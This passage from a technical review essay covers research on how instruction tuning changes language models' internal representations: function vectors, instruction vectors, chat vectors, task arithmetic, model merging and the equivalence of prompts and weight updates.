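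Heyman and Vandeputte then trained vectors whose strength depends on the activation at each token. They trained one version to reproduce the activations under the instruction, and another only to make the desired response more probable. When steering a single layer on the format constraints, the version trained on activations reached 29.3% in Phi-3 and 47.5% in Gemma 2 9B, while the version trained on responses reached 62.8% and 66.1%. For several types of constraint, training barely reduced the mismatch in activations, which suggests that these instructions change the model's states along more than one direction.

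The version trained on activations did better with personality traits such as sycophancy. A trait may be closer to a single direction that an instruction strengthens or weakens, whereas a vector can easily enforce a format constraint without reproducing what the instruction does inside the model.

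## Training stages compared: what instruction tuning changes inside the model

Post-training makes most models better at following instructions. It might teach the model to turn an instruction such as "Map a country to its capital city" into a usable internal state, or it might only teach the model to act on a state that the base model already forms but makes too little use of. Bigoulaeva and colleagues favour the second account, arguing that a base model already forms instruction vectors (IVs), but that these can't select circuits until the model is tuned. Davidson and colleagues' results with function vectors suggest the first account, because a base model can often act on a vector that its tuned version formed.

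Both groups used OLMo-2, whose developers released a base version, an SFT version, a DPO version and a final version trained with reinforcement learning. Each version after the base starts from the weights of the one before.

### Function vectors at each stage

Davidson and colleagues extracted instruction FVs from all four versions of OLMo-2-7B and added them back into the same version as it processed bare queries. The vectors worked least well in the base model, better after SFT, and better still after DPO. Reinforcement learning made little further difference. Both improvements also appeared when the researchers used the best layer for each vector instead of a fixed one. Demonstration FVs worked at every stage.

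It looks as if SFT and DPO build up a representation that the base model lacks. But the four versions are almost equally good at following a written instruction:

| OLMo-2-7B | Query alone | Ten examples | Best instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 16.9% | 72.9% | 85.7% |
| SFT | 14.8% | 77.4% | 87.0% |
| DPO | 14.0% | 76.9% | 86.7% |
| Final | 14.7% | 77.4% | 87.0% |

On these tasks, instruction tuning helped OLMo-2 more with examples than with instructions. It raised accuracy by 4.5 percentage points with ten examples and by 1.3 points with the best instruction. The 1.3-point gain is less than the standard error of about 2 points.

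The base model's weaker FVs therefore can't mean that it fails to understand instructions. The researchers also built each vector only from prompts that the model answered correctly, so the base model had worked out the task in every prompt used for its vector. It must have represented the task in a form that the summed outputs of 20 heads capture less well.

Perhaps the base model spreads an instruction's task information over more heads than the tuned model does, which would make it harder to extract. The causal scores give some support for this. The ten strongest heads account for a larger share of the top hundred's total effect with examples than with instructions. After tuning, the ratio of the first share to the second falls from 2.2 to 2.0 in OLMo-2-7B, from 1.9 to 1.6 in Llama-3.1-8B, and from 2.2 to 1.7 in Llama-2-7B. It also falls in both Llama-3.2 models. These calculations are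 not in the paper, and the ratio would also fall if tuning spread the effects of examples over more heads.

OLMo-2 may be an unusually favourable case for the base model. Davidson and colleagues don't discuss whether it was trained on instruction data before post-training, as its successor Olmo 3 was. If it was, the model would have had less left to learn from SFT. Tuning made a larger difference in the Llama models. With the best instruction, accuracy rose from 66% to 81% in Llama-2-7B, and by 7 to 10 points in the three newer models.

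### What happens to the heads

In the base models, the heads that matter only for instructions are on average several layers deeper than the heads that matter for examples. After post-training, the two groups are at almost the same depth. Davidson and colleagues conclude that post-training leaves the example heads unchanged and adds a different mechanism for instructions.

The evidence about the example heads is indirect. Instructions and examples share as many heads after tuning as before, though not necessarily the same ones, and the outputs of the shared heads don't become more alike.

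Tuning also changes the size of the heads' effects. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average CIE of the instruction heads more than doubles, while the average for the example heads barely changes. This fits the paper's conclusion well, but in Llama-3.2-3B the effects of both kinds of head roughly double. Tuning may leave the example heads in place while making the model respond to them more strongly.

It is less clear how tuning changes the instruction heads. Davidson and colleagues mention a proposal by Wu and colleagues, in *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following* (2024), that tuning may mainly change how a model processes the words that convey an instruction. If so, the instruction heads should respond strongly to those words. The task heads that Kahardipraja and colleagues found do get much of their information from the question, but the study included only post-trained models, so it can't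 show whether tuning produced the heads.

### Moving a tuned model's vector into its base model

Davidson and colleagues also added instruction FVs from the tuned models to the corresponding base models. Tuning starts from the base model's weights, so the two models' activations are probably similar enough for a vector from one to work in the other.

In Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-2-7B and OLMo-2-7B, vectors transferred from the tuned model raised the base model's accuracy on bare queries almost to the level they produce in the tuned model. They also worked better than the base model's own instruction function vectors. The effect was even stronger on prompts with shuffled examples. Stolfo and colleagues had already found that steering vectors for constraints can transfer from tuned models to base models.

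The two Llama-3.2 models were exceptions, with little effect or a slightly negative one. The researchers describe these models as distilled, meaning trained partly to imitate larger ones, but don't explain why this would matter. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the base version's own instruction FVs already worked well, so it had less to gain from better ones.

When a vector transferred from the tuned model works in the base model, it shows that the base model's layers after the insertion point could already carry out the task. The base model lacked a strong enough vector of its own. This is hard to reconcile with the view that tuning mainly teaches a model to use a representation it already forms.

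However, the vector transferred from the tuned model might succeed because it is longer, not because it represents the task better. The instruction heads may write larger outputs after tuning, and the test of adding one vector twice showed that the size of an intervention matters. Scaling the base model's own vector to the same length would be a simple control.

### The end of the instruction before and after tuning

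Bigoulaeva and colleagues examined an earlier point in the prompt, the last token of the instruction. Their probes separated the tasks almost perfectly in both base and tuned models, and they report superadditive effects at every training stage. However, the best layers to patch change between stages. For the flying task, the best pair is layers 4 and 8 in the base version of OLMo-2-1B, and layers 3 and 7 in the SFT and DPO versions. They conclude that post-training refines these states rather than changing their nature.

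The table shows the largest gain in the correct answer's reciprocal rank from patching one or two layers. It leaves out the tasks of counting objects and interpreting indirect replies, where no patch raised the reciprocal rank by more than 0.01.

| Task | 1B base | 1B SFT | 1B DPO | 7B base | 7B SFT | 7B DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Comparative | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
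| Animal colour | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Can it fly? | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Metaphors | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Sarcasm | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.07 |

In the smaller model, the base version gains at least as much as the tuned versions on every task, and much more on three of them. In the 7-billion-parameter model, no training stage consistently gains the most.

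Bigoulaeva and colleagues say that patching helps the tuned 7B models more than the base one, which is true of the answer's logit but not of its rank. On the metaphor task, for example, the best logit gain rises from 0.55 in the base model to 2.6 after SFT and 4.1 after DPO. The logit is the less reliable of the two measures. Comparing gains across training stages is also risky, because the models may rank the answer differently before patching.

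These results suggest that a base model can use the IVs it forms. Each experiment patches a state into the same version of the model that produced it, so when a patch makes the base model rank the right answer higher, the base model has used its own IV.

The claim that tuning is indispensable is narrower. It says that only in a tuned model does the IV determine which heads process the query. The relevant evidence comes from path tracing in the 1-billion-parameter models. The more an instruction selects its own heads, the fewer heads the antonym and comparative tasks should share. These are the shares of active heads that the two tasks have in common:

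| Attention links followed per head | Layers 6–9: base | SFT | DPO | Layers 10–15: base | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 1.00 | – | 0.68 | 0.81 | – | 0.77 |

In layers 6 to 9, the overlap is lower after tuning in every row. When the method follows three links, the two tasks use the same heads in the base model but share about two thirds of them in the DPO model. This is the best evidence for the claim. But in the last six layers, tuning can lower or raise the overlap, depending on the number of links.

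The base model must also have some way of treating the two tasks differently. Both tasks use the query "hot", so whenever the model answers "hotter" after one instruction and "cold" after the other, the instruction has changed how it processes that word. The model could use the same heads for both tasks, as long as their outputs differ. The overlap scores are therefore consistent with tuning making the tasks' circuits more separate, but they don't show that the base model can't select between tasks.

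### Instruction following from very little training

If base models already form and use task representations, they should need little training to follow instructions. Hewitt and colleagues found that training on only 1,030 responses, without the instructions, was nearly enough. Fewer than 10% of the responses began by rephrasing the request, but the model could have learned the link to instructions indirectly from those. Removing the rephrasings hardly changed OLMo-7B's win rate against its instruction-tuned counterpart.

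They then trained the models on a single kind of task and tested them on general requests, with these win rates:

| Training data | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Python code from descriptions | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| School mathematics problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems from titles | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes from titles | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

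A model trained only to write poems wrote in that style when a request resembled its training data, and otherwise gave an ordinary response. Chess was the only training data that made almost no difference, perhaps because lists of moves have so little in common with the answers people want.

Hewitt and colleagues also tried a method that needs no further training. They wrote three simple rules that together assign a probability to every possible next token, and multiplied these probabilities by the base model's. One rule slowly raises the probability of ending the response, another penalizes repetition, and the last changes the probabilities of 15 words by fixed amounts. With these rules, Llama-2-7B's win rate rose to 24.4%.

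None of the rules depends on what the instruction means, so any connection between the request and the response must come from the base model. It apparently could already make that connection but was too likely to repeat itself or keep writing. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) describes two compatible findings. Lin and colleagues compared models' predictions before and after tuning and found that most of the changes were in stylistic tokens, such as transitional words. Ren and colleagues concluded that tuning aligns instructions with knowledge the model already has.

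A model with the rules still falls well short of an instruction-tuned one, as does a model trained on one kind of task. The gap could come from better representations of instructions, or simply from better judgement about what a good response looks like. Win rates can't distinguish between these explanations, and they are measured on open-ended requests, where style and length matter much more than they do for a one-word answer like "Cairo".

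### Does tuning have the same effect as an example?

Older research asks whether tuning changes a model's internal state in the same way that examples in the prompt do. In *Exploring the Relationship Between In-Context Learning and Instruction Tuning*, Duan, Tang and colleagues (2023) tested the base Llama-2-7B model in three situations. In the first, the model read an instruction to classify the sentiment of a film review, followed by the review. In the second, it also read a solved example. In the third, they trained the model on that example for ten rounds, then gave it only the instruction and the review. They repeated this 30 times and compared the hidden states at the last token of the prompt, mainly in the final layer.

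The model's internal state after reading an example in the prompt had a similarity of about 0.9 to its state after training on that example. Neither state was very similar to the model's state without an example. Duan and colleagues conclude that learning from examples in the prompt is implicitly a form of instruction tuning.

The final layer's state at the last token determines the next word, so two models that are both about to write "positive" or "negative" will have similar states there, however they arrived at that answer. The intermediate layers are more informative about the task. Similarity was high in the early layers, where the example had not yet had much effect, low in the middle of the network, and higher again towards the output.

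Replacing the sentiment example with an English sentence and its Czech translation left the similarity on sentiment queries high. A translation example can't show how to classify a review, so most of what the two states share must be more general, such as a readiness to answer in the given format. Training on the example without its instruction made the states less alike.

The result was weaker in the 13-billion-parameter model, where the state without an example was already similar to the other two. Duan and colleagues attribute this to the larger model's ability to understand the task from the instruction alone. The similarity is early evidence that a base model can extract a task from an instruction. The study provides less evidence about instruction tuning as developers practise it, because training on one example teaches a model that example's task and format, while SFT covers a broad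 range of requests.

### When further tuning makes a model forget

Tuning can also make a model worse at tasks it could do before. In *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained four chat models from the Llama and Mistral families on sequences of new tasks. After each task, they retested the models on general benchmarks and extracted demonstration FVs for those benchmarks.

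In all 12 combinations of model and task sequence in the main results, training lowered performance more when the prompt included examples than when it didn't. In Llama-2-7B-chat, training on a sequence of classification tasks lowered average performance by 4.5 points without examples and by 19.6 points with five. Narrow training can do more damage to a model's ability to learn from examples, even though that ability may develop first.

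Performance on a benchmark tended to fall as its function vector moved away from its original direction, and to recover when the vector moved back. To test whether the shift causes the drop, Jiang and colleagues added the original model's function vector to the retrained model. This raised scores by an average of 7.3 points on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text. Subtracting the vector of the newly trained task also helped, in one case raising the HellaSwag score from 39.5 to 49.1. Both figures come from the best of several layers, so they somewhat overstate the benefit.

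The researchers conclude that the model keeps its machinery for an old task, but the prompt now activates the function of a newer task instead. Both here and in the transfer from tuned to base models, a vector from another version of the model triggers an ability that the prompt alone doesn't fully bring out. The recovery was only partial, though, so some of the machinery may also have changed.

To prevent the shift, Jiang and colleagues added two penalties to the training objective:

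$$\ell = \ell_{\mathrm{LM}} + \alpha_1\,\ell_{\mathrm{FV}} + \alpha_2\,\ell_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here $\ell_{\mathrm{LM}}$ is the ordinary prediction error on the new task. The term $\ell_{\mathrm{FV}}$ grows as the outputs of the function-vector heads move away from their values before training on that task. The term $\ell_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's predictions are from those of the previous version with the new task's function vector added. Penalizing this difference encourages the model to learn the task through a function it already has. The weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ set the strength of the penalties.

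In Llama-2-7B-chat, training on the classification sequence reduced the average score with five examples from 54.4 to 27.7 on a slightly larger set of benchmarks. With the penalties, that average was 53.2, and performance on the new tasks improved from 83.8 to 85.5. Across all the training methods and task sequences, the penalties raised this model's scores by an average of 17.5 points with examples and 5.4 without. They sometimes made new tasks harder to learn, and in the worst case lowered scores on them by 8.8 points.

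The set of heads with the largest causal effects also changed during this training, whereas Davidson and colleagues found little sign of change in the example heads after ordinary post-training. The difference may be due to the training data, since a long run of similar tasks encourages a model to apply the same function to everything, while a broad mixture of requests requires it to keep many functions available.

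### Forming the representation or using it

Base models can follow many short instructions, their states at the end of an instruction identify the task, and patching in those states helps them at least as much as it helps the tuned models. These results suggest that tuning doesn't create instruction representations from nothing. Several base models also responded well to a vector from their tuned versions, so the results don't favour the idea that tuning mainly teaches a model to use these representations.

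A third possibility fits both sets of experiments better. Tuning may mostly make the model carry the task more strongly, and through fewer heads, from the instruction to the last token of the prompt, where it has to answer. The clearest improvement is in the function vectors, which come from that last token, and not in the IVs, which come from the end of the instruction. This would also explain why OLMo-2's function vectors improved while its accuracy hardly did. The base model would already have been getting enough information to the last token, but in a form that was harder to extract.

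Swapping IVs between the base and tuned models would test this more directly. If tuning mainly improves how a model uses the state at the end of an instruction, the base model's IV should work much better in the tuned model than in the base model. If tuning mainly improves the state itself, the tuned model's IV should bring the base model close to the tuned model's performance.

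## Weight differences between base and tuned models

An instruction function vector from a tuned model often works in its base model, even though the two models' weights differ. Researchers can also add this difference in weights to a third model with the same architecture, which may give it some of the tuned model's abilities without further training.

### Task arithmetic

Ilharco and colleagues set out this method in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, which they posted in late 2022. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Task Arithmetic*, restate its two formulas:

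$$\tau = \theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \sum_i \lambda_i \tau_i$$

Here $\theta$ is the list of all the weights in a model, $\tau$ is a weight difference, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly to apply it. Suppose tuning moves one weight from 0.50 to 0.53, so its entry in $\tau$ is 0.03. With $\lambda = 1$, adding $\tau$ to a third model moves that weight from 0.48 to 0.51. Subtracting a difference can make a model worse at a task, which is useful for removing unwanted behaviour.

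### Chat vectors

Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, applied the method to a practical problem. Meta had turned Llama 2 into a chat model with supervised training and reinforcement learning from human feedback, but the result worked best in English, and repeating the process in another language would be expensive. The researchers continued to pretrain the base Llama-2-13B on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese, then added the difference between Meta's chat model and Meta's base model:

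$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{Chinese}} + (\theta_{\text{chat}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

For comparison, they fine-tuned the same Chinese model on about 80,000 prompts and responses written by GPT-4, plus some translation and summarization data. They also tested Chinese-LLaMA, which another group had developed. GPT-4 scored the answers to 80 general questions from 0 to 10, with its own answers counting as a 10.

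| Added to the Chinese model | Traditional Chinese Llama | Chinese-LLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 6.13 | 7.58 |
| Chat vector | 7.03 | 7.07 |
| Chat vector at half strength | – | 4.61 |
| Fine-tuning and chat vector | 7.37 | 7.86 |
| Fine-tuning and chat vector at half strength | – | 7.89 |

The chat vector did better than fine-tuning in one model and worse in the other, and combining the two did better than either alone. This isn't a clean comparison of methods, because the chat vector contains the effects of all of Meta's tuning, including training on human feedback. It does show that a weight change learned mostly from English conversations still works after a lot of further training in Chinese. The vector also made responses safer. On prompts about insults, 66.0% of the fine-tuned Traditional Chinese model's responses were unsafe, compared with 13.5% for the model with the chat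 vector.

The main side effect was that models often answered in English. With the full chat vector, Chinese-LLaMA answered only 65.0% of the general questions and 20.9% of the safety prompts in Chinese. Halving the vector raised both figures to almost 100%, but the quality score dropped to 4.61, and unsafe responses to the insult prompts rose from 2.5% to 47.5%. The half-strength vector worked well only in the model that had already been fine-tuned in Chinese. The weight difference evidently contains a tendency to answer in English as well as a tendency to follow instructions, and changing its strength affects both.

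Fine-tuning also caused a language problem in a 7-billion-parameter version, where it reduced the score on the English questions to 1.64. The model with the chat vector scored 7.04.

### Turning the tuning up and down

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, used strength as an experimental variable. They studied another side effect, which is that tuned models are bad at making random choices. If a prompt asks for A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%, about 140 of 200 responses should be A. They measured the error as the total variation distance between the target probabilities $p$ and the observed shares $q$:

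$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

A model that always answers A has an error of 0.30. Keeping the prompts the same, the researchers added between 0 and 1.25 times the tuning difference to the base model. These are the average errors over five targets:

| Share of the difference added | OLMo-2, base to SFT | Qwen2.5, base to Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 0.236 | 0.198 |
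| 1 (released tuned model) | 0.317 | 0.459 |
| 1.25 | 0.410 | 0.519 |

The error keeps rising beyond the amount of tuning the developers applied. It also rises with each later stage of OLMo-2's post-training, to 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. Extra training alone isn't enough to raise the error. Qwen2.5-Coder, which had trillions of extra tokens of pretraining but no instruction tuning, had an error of 0.168, slightly below the base model's 0.203 in the same test.

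Tuned models can understand a requested distribution even when their samples don't match it. GPT-4o had an average error of 0.52 when it sampled one answer at a time, but only 0.03 when Jang and colleagues asked it to describe the distribution. Tuning seems to concentrate probability on one answer, which complicates comparisons of attention heads before and after tuning. The CIE is a change in probability, so the same output from a head could score higher in a tuned model if that model's probabilities are more concentrated. This might partly explain why the effects of both instruction heads and example heads roughly doubled after tuning in Llama-3.2-3B.

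### A chat vector doesn't contain a task

A function vector (FV) specifies a task, while a chat vector makes the model more likely to follow whatever instruction the prompt contains, whether that is to name a capital or write a poem. If a researcher adds the demonstration FV for capitals when the prompt is only "Egypt", the model may answer "Cairo". If the researcher instead adds a chat vector to the model's weights, the prompt still has to include an instruction to name the capital.

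The success of chat vectors isn't evidence that models condense an instruction into a compact internal state, because a chat vector could work just as well in a model that rereads the whole instruction before every word. Similarly, a working FV or IV doesn't show that tuning makes a simple change to the weights that researchers can add to other models.

The chat vector is general because of what the chat model learned, not because it is a weight difference. Fine-tuning a model only on capitals would also produce a weight difference, but one specific to that task.

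### Instruction following next to other skills

Developers often train an instruction-tuned model further to make a specialist in mathematics or code. Chen and colleagues suspect that this also reinforces instruction following, so that merging several specialists adds the same general component several times and makes the model's text worse. They tried to find the layers responsible by comparing two differences in each layer:

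$$\cos(\tau_{\text{both}}, \tau_{\text{instr}}), \qquad \tau_{\text{both}} = \theta_{\text{specialist}} - \theta_{\text{base}}, \quad \tau_{\text{instr}} = \theta_{\text{instruct}} - \theta_{\text{base}}$$

They take high similarity as a sign that a layer mainly serves instruction following. When merging models, they give the specialist's own difference, $\tau_{\text{task}} = \theta_{\text{specialist}} - \theta_{\text{instruct}}$, a small weight in those layers and a larger weight elsewhere.

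Because $\tau_{\text{both}}$ is the sum of $\tau_{\text{instr}}$ and $\tau_{\text{task}}$, its cosine similarity to $\tau_{\text{instr}}$ depends heavily on how much the specialist training changed a layer. Suppose $\tau_{\text{instr}}$ is (3, 0) in two layers, while $\tau_{\text{task}}$ is (0, 1) in the first and (0, 4) in the second. The similarities are 0.95 and 0.60, even though $\tau_{\text{task}}$ is at right angles to $\tau_{\text{instr}}$ in both layers. Comparing $\tau_{\text{task}}$ with $\tau_{\text{instr}}$ directly would be a better test of whether the two skills overlap.

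The method had modest benefits. Chen and colleagues merged versions of Gemma-2-9B tuned for mathematics and code with a version that no longer refuses harmful requests. The merged model scored 84.3% on school mathematics, compared with 82.4% under ordinary task arithmetic, and solved two more of 164 programming problems. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of prediction error, was 10.4 instead of 11.9. Some of the improvement may come from adding less of each difference than task arithmetic does at the same $\lambda$, since the layer weights average about one half.

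Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RAIN-Merging*, combined instruction following with reasoning. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before answering, and often get the answer right but ignore the requested format. The researchers calculated how the weights of an instruction-tuned model and a reasoning model each differed from those of their shared base model. The main directions of the two differences were nearly at right angles in every layer, with similarities below 0.1, which suggested to the researchers that adding one to the other would cause little interference.

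Ordinary task arithmetic still caused some. In 6.4% of the merged model's responses, the marker that ends the reasoning was missing, so the reasoning ran into the answer. Huang, Liu and colleagues therefore adjusted the instruction difference before adding it. For each weight matrix, they removed the part of the difference $\Delta$ that would affect the activations $h_t$ at the marker tokens, leaving a matrix $\Delta^{\perp}$ with

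$$\Delta^{\perp} h_t = 0$$

for the markers in 150 sample texts. They then used 365 further samples to scale each part of the network. Parts whose heads attended to the instruction while the model wrote the text it governed got more weight, and parts whose heads attended to it at irrelevant points got less. After this, no markers were missing. The table shows average scores for models with about 7 billion parameters:

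| Model | Instruction following (4 benchmarks) | Reasoning and general ability (9 benchmarks) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned model | 52.9 | 43.3 |
| Reasoning model | 44.1 | 51.0 |
| Reasoning model after SFT on the same samples | 45.1 | 49.5 |
| Task arithmetic | 46.0 | 49.6 |
| RAIN-Merging | 48.1 | 55.6 |

The merged model closes a little under half of the gap in instruction following, and its reasoning also improves. It gained 7.8 points on IFEval and between 2.4 and 2.9 points on the other three benchmarks. The 365 samples came from IFEval, but that probably doesn't fully explain the larger gain there, because task arithmetic uses no samples and also gained most on IFEval.

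Low cosine similarity between two weight differences is weak evidence that the corresponding skills are separate, because even random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles. In $n$ dimensions, their cosine similarity typically has a magnitude of around $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is below 0.02 for 4,096 dimensions. Two weight differences with low similarity can also change the model's behaviour in similar ways.

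### Moving the tuning to a different kind of model

Qin, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026) found a clear case of this in *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights*. A diffusion language model starts with masked tokens and fills them in over many steps, in a flexible order rather than from left to right. Developers often make one by retraining an ordinary language model, sometimes on hundreds of billions of tokens. Qin and colleagues asked whether the weight difference from tuning the ordinary model still works after this conversion.

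In a controlled test, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and Dream-7B, a diffusion model made from it, on the same 100,000 mathematics problems. They did the same with a pair of coding models and 100,000 coding examples. Adding the weight changes from training the non-diffusion model to the untuned diffusion model gave much of the benefit of training the diffusion model directly, and sometimes more.

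The cosine similarity between the two models' weight differences was only 0.009 for mathematics and 0.016 for coding. Qin and colleagues then added each difference to the same diffusion model and compared the changes in its final-layer activations. The activation changes were much more alike than the weight differences, and much more alike than when they used a randomized difference of the same size. Training can evidently produce related internal changes through quite different changes to the weights.

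Differences from publicly released instruction-tuned models also transferred. The table shows accuracy for Dream-7B:

| Model | Instruction following (IFEval) | Mathematics (MATH-500) |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion base model | 49.7% | 20.8% |
| Base model plus Qwen's instruction difference | 59.2% | 40.2% |
| Dream's own instruction-tuned version | 63.0% | 38.4% |
| Mixture of both differences | 72.8% | 45.0% |

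The transfer doesn't always work. It lowered two of three scores for DiffuCoder, a diffusion model for code. In the opposite direction, adding Dream's difference to the ordinary Qwen model reduced accuracy on school mathematics from 62.5% to 56.0%. Qin and colleagues suggest that the diffusion model inherits the features that the ordinary model's tuning builds on, whereas the ordinary model lacks features that appeared during the conversion. Differences from continued pretraining, which were 70 to 82 times larger than those from tuning, didn't transfer either.

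Most of the transfer's effect came from changes to the MLPs rather than to attention. Studies of function vectors examine only attention head outputs, so they may miss much of what tuning changes, except where the changed MLPs affect the inputs to later heads.

### How a prompt can act like a weight change

Even without training, a prompt can have the same effect as a change to the weights, although the weights stay the same. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove that this equivalence is exact for a layer that consists of attention followed by an MLP.

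Let $A$ be the attention output at the last token when the model reads only the query, and $A + D$ the output when some context comes before the query. The context can be an instruction, examples or anything else. The MLP first multiplies this vector by a matrix $W$, which gives

$$W(A + D) = WA + WD$$

To get the same result from the query alone, one needs a matrix $M$ that can be added to $W$ and satisfies $MA = WD$. One solution is

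$$M = \frac{W D A^\top}{\lVert A \rVert^2}$$

because $A^\top A = \lVert A \rVert^2$, so multiplying $M$ by $A$ leaves $WD$. It follows that

$$W(A + D) = \left(W + \frac{W D A^\top}{\lVert A \rVert^2}\right) A$$

The matrix $M$ is a column, $WD$, times a row, $A^\top$, so it has rank one. The formula requires only that $A$ isn't zero. Other matrices would also work, but Dherin and colleagues show that this one has the smallest sum of squared entries.

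Here is a worked example in two dimensions:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad D = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

With the context, the MLP receives $A + D = (3, 1)$, and multiplying by $W$ gives (5, 10). To get this without the context, first calculate $WD = (2, 6)$ and $\lVert A \rVert^2 = 2$. Then

$$M = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 6 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 3 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (W + M)A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 3 \\ 6 & 4 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 5 \\ 10 \end{pmatrix}$$

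In a real transformer, the attention output also bypasses the MLP through the residual stream, so the equivalent weight change needs a second part that adds $D$ to the layer's output. In *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Innocenti and Achour (2025) extended the result to every token position, to later layers and to layers with normalization. They tested it on small transformers that learn linear functions from examples.

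*Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) covers the designs of current model families such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen. In one test, the researchers asked Gemma 3 to write a weather forecast for Mars as a slightly annoyed robot. They then removed the prompt and changed the model's weights to reproduce its effect, recalculating them for each new token. With 32-bit numbers, the modified model chose the same tokens as the original. With less precise 16-bit numbers, 87.5% of the tokens matched, and a more stable version of the calculation raised this to 100%.

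### What the identity doesn't show

The weight change depends on the query. In the example above, suppose a second query gives $A' = (1, -1)$, and the context again adds $D = (2, 0)$. The correct result is $W(3, -1) = (1, 8)$. But $M A'$ is zero, so the modified matrix gives $(-1, 2)$, the same result as with no context. A change calculated for "Egypt" may have no effect for "Peru", so it isn't a stored rule for naming capitals.

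The identity holds for any context, including random words, and even for an untrained network, so it also can't show that instructions and examples share a representation. It doesn't offer a new way to compare them either. For the same query, an instruction and a set of examples produce two matrices that, in the first layer, have the same row $A^\top$ and differ only in the column $WD$. The cosine similarity between the matrices therefore equals the cosine similarity between the two columns, which can be calculated directly from the activations.

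Some researchers have proposed that models learn from examples by a hidden form of gradient descent, the procedure that ordinary training uses to reduce the loss. Dherin and colleagues show that adding context tokens one at a time produces a series of weight changes with this form, though they acknowledge that the form follows from algebra. Any series of changes can be written as gradient descent if the loss is chosen afterwards to fit each step. For example, changing a weight from 2 to 5 is a step of gradient descent with step size 1 on the loss $-3w$.

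There is some evidence that examples in the prompt produce real learning in simple cases. For a simplified kind of attention with specially chosen weights, the weight change implied by the examples is exactly one step of gradient descent on the squared prediction error. In a transformer trained on linear functions, the implied weight changes pointed in much the same direction as those from training it on the same examples. For language models, Goldwaser and colleagues caution that being able to express context as a weight change doesn't mean the model runs gradient descent.

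### Turning a prompt into a reusable weight change

Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, looked for a single weight change that would replace an instruction for many queries. They ran Gemma 3 1B on the same queries and answers with and without the instruction. At each token $i$, this gives an attention output without the instruction, $a_i$, and the change that the instruction causes, $\delta_i$. They then looked for one matrix that comes as close as possible to producing the right change at every token:

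$$\Delta = \arg\min_M \sum_i \lVert M a_i - W\delta_i \rVert^2$$

Mazzawi and colleagues also averaged the changes $\delta_i$ to get a single vector, much as Stolfo and colleagues averaged the differences between prompts with and without a constraint. Mazzawi and colleagues see their derivation as a theoretical justification for such averages. The derivation shows that the mean approximates the changes with less squared error than any other single vector, but this is true of the mean of any set of vectors. It doesn't show that one vector approximates the changes well, or that the model uses that vector.

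The researchers calculated each "thought patch" from five or ten samples and tested it on new queries without the instruction:

| Task | With the instruction | With the patch instead |
|---|---|---|
| Add or multiply three digits | 100% | 100% |
| French to English (similarity to the correct word) | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Spanish to English (similarity to the correct word) | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| Country to capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |

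The arithmetic figures are the best results over ten rounds of fitting, so they somewhat overstate performance. On the other tasks, one fixed weight change replaces most of the instruction's effect for translating words but much less of it for naming capitals. This patch differs from a chat vector, which also changes the weights, because it makes the model do one particular task without being asked.

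The patches are also sensitive to wording. Mazzawi and colleagues made patches from small dictionaries of invented entries, which the model could know only from the prompt. With 32 entries, the patched model correctly answered 91% of questions phrased the same way as the samples, but only 43% of those phrased differently. Many matrices fit five or ten samples about equally well, and most of them can't be expected to work on unfamiliar prompts.

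The same procedure could start from worked examples instead of an instruction. Testing both patches on the same reworded queries would compare the two ways of giving a task on more than the single query that the rank-one identity relies on.
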